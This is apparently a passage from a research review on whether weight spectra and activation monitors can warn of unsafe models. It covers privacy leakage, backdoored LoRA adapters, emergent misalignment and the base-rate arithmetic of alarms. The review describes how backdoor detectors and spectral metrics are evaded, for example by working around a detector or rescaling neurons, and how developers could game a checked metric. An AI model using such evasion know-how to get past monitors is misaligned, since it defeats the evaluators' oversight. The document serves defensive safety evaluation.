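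Perfect detection is also out of reach for many networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs using the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. On ImageNet networks, restricting the distance to the most informative directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions differed between unfamiliar datasets, so an evaluator would need examples of the unfamiliar data to find them.

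### Privacy leakage

The most direct test of whether a whole model's weight spectra can predict a safety-relevant property is about privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The strongest attacks require a lot of computation because the attacker first trains many similar models for comparison. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, Preen and Smith (2026) tested whether WeightWatcher's measures could serve as a substitute that needs less computation. They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical records, and attacked each one using 64 comparison models.

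The table gives rank correlations with the attack's overall success and with its success when it may misidentify at most one in a thousand non-members as members. The generalization gap is the usual low-compute indicator of leakage.

| Measure | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, Volkert | Strict, CIFAR-10 | Strict, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
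| Density exponent | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank was the best indicator of overall success on CIFAR-10 and close to the best on Volkert. Adding its logarithm to the generalization gap raised the share of variance explained from 43% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 38% to 62% on Volkert. But Preen and Smith fitted and assessed these models on the same 44 networks. They also note that stable rank seems to act mainly as a proxy for network capacity, since larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank. The study doesn't test whether stable rank adds any information beyond matrix size, which an evaluator can read from the model file.

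Stable rank did poorly on the strict test, which is closer to a realistic attack. When Preen and Smith used it to pick out high-risk networks, its AUROC was 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on Volkert, which is worse than chance. The log α-norm did better, with 0.79 and 0.70. However, small values accompanied more leakage, while heavy-tailed self-regularization treats small values as a sign of quality, so a developer who chose models by this measure could be choosing the ones that leak more. The study does not involve distribution shift, because the attack concerns the training data.

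### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary test data rarely contain the trigger, so a backdoor amounts to a deliberate out-of-distribution failure. A warning based on the weights would be especially valuable because the evaluator doesn't know which input to test.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* describes a test by Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) on LoRA adapters, small files that modify a model by adding a low-rank matrix to some of its weights. For four matrices in one layer, they computed the largest singular value of the change, that value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, the overall size of the change and a measure of how extreme its individual entries are. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 400 harmless and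 100 backdoored adapters. All three classifiers made no mistakes on 50 new adapters of each kind.

This is the best evidence so far that the shape of a spectrum can reveal unsafe behaviour. Used alone, the entropy had an average AUROC between 0.75 and 0.82, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for the size of the change. But the new backdoors used the same two types of trigger as the training examples, and the study assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The detector flagged none of the 50 harmless adapters, but with a sample that small, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%.

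Other work shows that such detectors can easily stop working when the model changes or its maker works around them. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found that a statistic based on the size of weight changes separated harmless from backdoored adapters perfectly on one model, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on a larger one. A detector based on the model's behaviour carried over without adjustment. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used two small models and recovered part of the trigger from the weights in all 14 ordinary cases. The method failed in all 16 cases in which the model's maker had worked around it.

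*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the directions in which the weights changed most. While the fine-tuned model is in use, the monitor records how strongly the model's activations normally point along these directions and flags any input that falls outside the normal range. Across nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the inputs that contained a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%. Detection rates varied much more, from 36% to 95%, for questions on topics that a model had been trained to forget. Without the original model, the monitor was unreliable, with perfect detection for some models and close to chance for others.

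### Narrow training that generalizes badly

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Safety evaluators would most like to forecast this kind of failure because the harm appears outside the training task.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked emergent misalignment in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations under contrasting instructions to find a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A predictor trained on earlier runs estimated the rate of misaligned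 answers from these seven numbers. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if the actual rate was above 6%.

The table shows the results on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning datasets that the predictor had not seen.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven principal components of the activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
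| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The last row tests a crude but purely spectral measure, the size of the weight update, which depends only on the update's singular values. It missed half the dangerous checkpoints, and measuring the size separately for each layer reduced the misses to 17%. The principal components use eigenvectors but still did much worse than directions chosen for their meaning.

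A control experiment by Nghiem and colleagues helps explain why the size of an activation shift is a poor guide to misalignment. They fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the models, the harmless training moved the activations about 70% as far as the dangerous training but caused almost no misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the direction of the shift matters. When a model's original activations on training and evaluation prompts occupied more similar subspaces, narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations on both sets of prompts in more similar ways.

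The trait monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the model crossed the misalignment threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Advance warning matters less here than for alarms whose alternative is held-out loss, because the alternative to this monitor is evaluating the model's answers, which takes a lot of resources. The monitor also needs examples of dangerous fine-tuning. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets from its training data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all dangerous checkpoints before they recalibrated it and 16% afterwards.

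No published study appears to have tested whether a fitted exponent or a soft rank can predict harmful behaviour of this kind under distribution shift. The backdoor classifier comes closest, but it was trained on examples of the types of tampering it recognizes.

### What an alarm is worth when harm is rare

If harmful updates are rare, most of the warnings from even an accurate alarm can be false. Suppose 5 of 100 updates are harmful, and an alarm detects 80% of harmful updates but also goes off for 10% of harmless ones. On average, it catches 4 harmful updates and gives 9.5 false warnings, so only about 30% of its warnings are correct.

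In the study of emergent misalignment, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous, a far higher share than a developer would expect in normal work. The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct would change with the share of dangerous checkpoints if the error rates stayed the same.

| Share of cases that are harmful | Correct alarms, example above | Correct alarms, trait monitor |
|---|---|---|
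| 46% | 87% | 98% |
| 5% | 30% | 72% |
| 1% | 7% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 5% |

If only 30% of alarms are correct, an alarm can still justify testing an update, though it is a poor reason to reject one. Testing the 13.5 flagged updates finds 4 harmful ones, compared with an average of 0.7 from testing the same number at random.

Whether this is good enough depends on how much damage a missed harmful update would do. Suppose a thorough test costs c, a missed harmful update costs L, the test is always right, and the alarm is free. The expected costs for 100 updates are as follows.

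| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Test nothing | 5L |
| Test flagged updates only | 13.5c + L |
| Test everything | 100c |

Testing only the flagged updates is cheapest when L is between about 3.4 and 86.5 times c. If a test costs $10,000, that is a harm of about $34,000 to $865,000. If the harm would be greater, the developer should test every update, and the alarm can at most help decide which ones to test first or most thoroughly. The harms that safety evaluators worry about most are probably above $865,000, so a spectral alarm is more useful to them for adding tests than for skipping them.

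The same calculation applies to any alarm the developer already has that needs fewer resources. If held-out loss catches the same four harmful updates, the spectrum is useful only if it catches the fifth or reduces the number of false alarms. An unflagged update isn't necessarily safe. In the example, 86.5 updates go unflagged, and one of them is harmful.

### Training towards the metric

Once developers know which number an evaluator checks, they may train models to score well on it. They may do this honestly, since training for heavier tails, as HTMuon does, can improve performance. But the exponent then becomes a less useful alarm. Suppose sound models usually have an average exponent near 3 and weak ones near 5, and a threshold of 4 separates them. If every developer adds a penalty that pushes the exponent to 3, weak models will pass too, unless the penalty also fixes whatever made them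 weak. Results from the networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained with fixed exponents suggest that the penalty might not fix this.

Selection can have a similar effect without any penalty. Suppose a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one with the best marker value. If the marker is normally distributed, the chosen model's value will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If the marker's correlation with true robustness is 0.4, the model's robustness will be only about 1 standard deviation above average. The marker overstates the chosen model's robustness because the developer used it to choose.

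A spectral metric can also stop being predictive when nobody is optimizing for it, as Wilson and colleagues found with α̂ on newer image classifiers. Deliberate evasion is even easier, because a supplier can change a ReLU network's spectral exponents just by rescaling its neurons. An evaluator can reduce these problems by keeping at least one measurement out of both training and model selection, and by revalidating the alarm whenever training methods change.

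### Tests to pass before an evaluator relies on an alarm

The following tests would show whether a spectral alarm deserves a place in a safety evaluation.

1. **A fixed recipe.** The developers of the alarm specify the layers, inputs, formula, centring and threshold before they see the test results. Otherwise, they could choose whichever of many spectral numbers happened to work.
2. **A defined failure.** They measure harmful behaviour directly, on inputs unlike those used in training. A fall in benchmark accuracy or an unusual feature vector is not a substitute.
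3. **Better than simple measurements.** The alarm improves on in-distribution accuracy, held-out loss, output confidence, model size and the size of the update. If it learns from labelled failures, the competing methods get the same labels.
4. **New kinds of failure.** It works on model families, training methods and types of harm that were absent from its calibration data. A random split of similar models is too easy.
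5. **Few false alarms on healthy updates.** The healthy runs include harmless fine-tuning that changes the model a great deal. Thirty such runs without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate per run is below about 10%.
6. **Enough time to act.** An alarm meant to stop training goes off before the best cheap alternative does. One meant only to trigger further tests can go off at the same time as the damage, provided that it costs much less than those tests.
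7. **Resistance to evasion.** A separate team tries to build a harmful model that passes, knowing how the alarm works. Without this test, an evaluator should use the alarm only where the supplier has no reason to hide anything.
8. **A better decision.** At a realistic rate of harm, acting on the alarm prevents more harm than spending the same money on direct tests.
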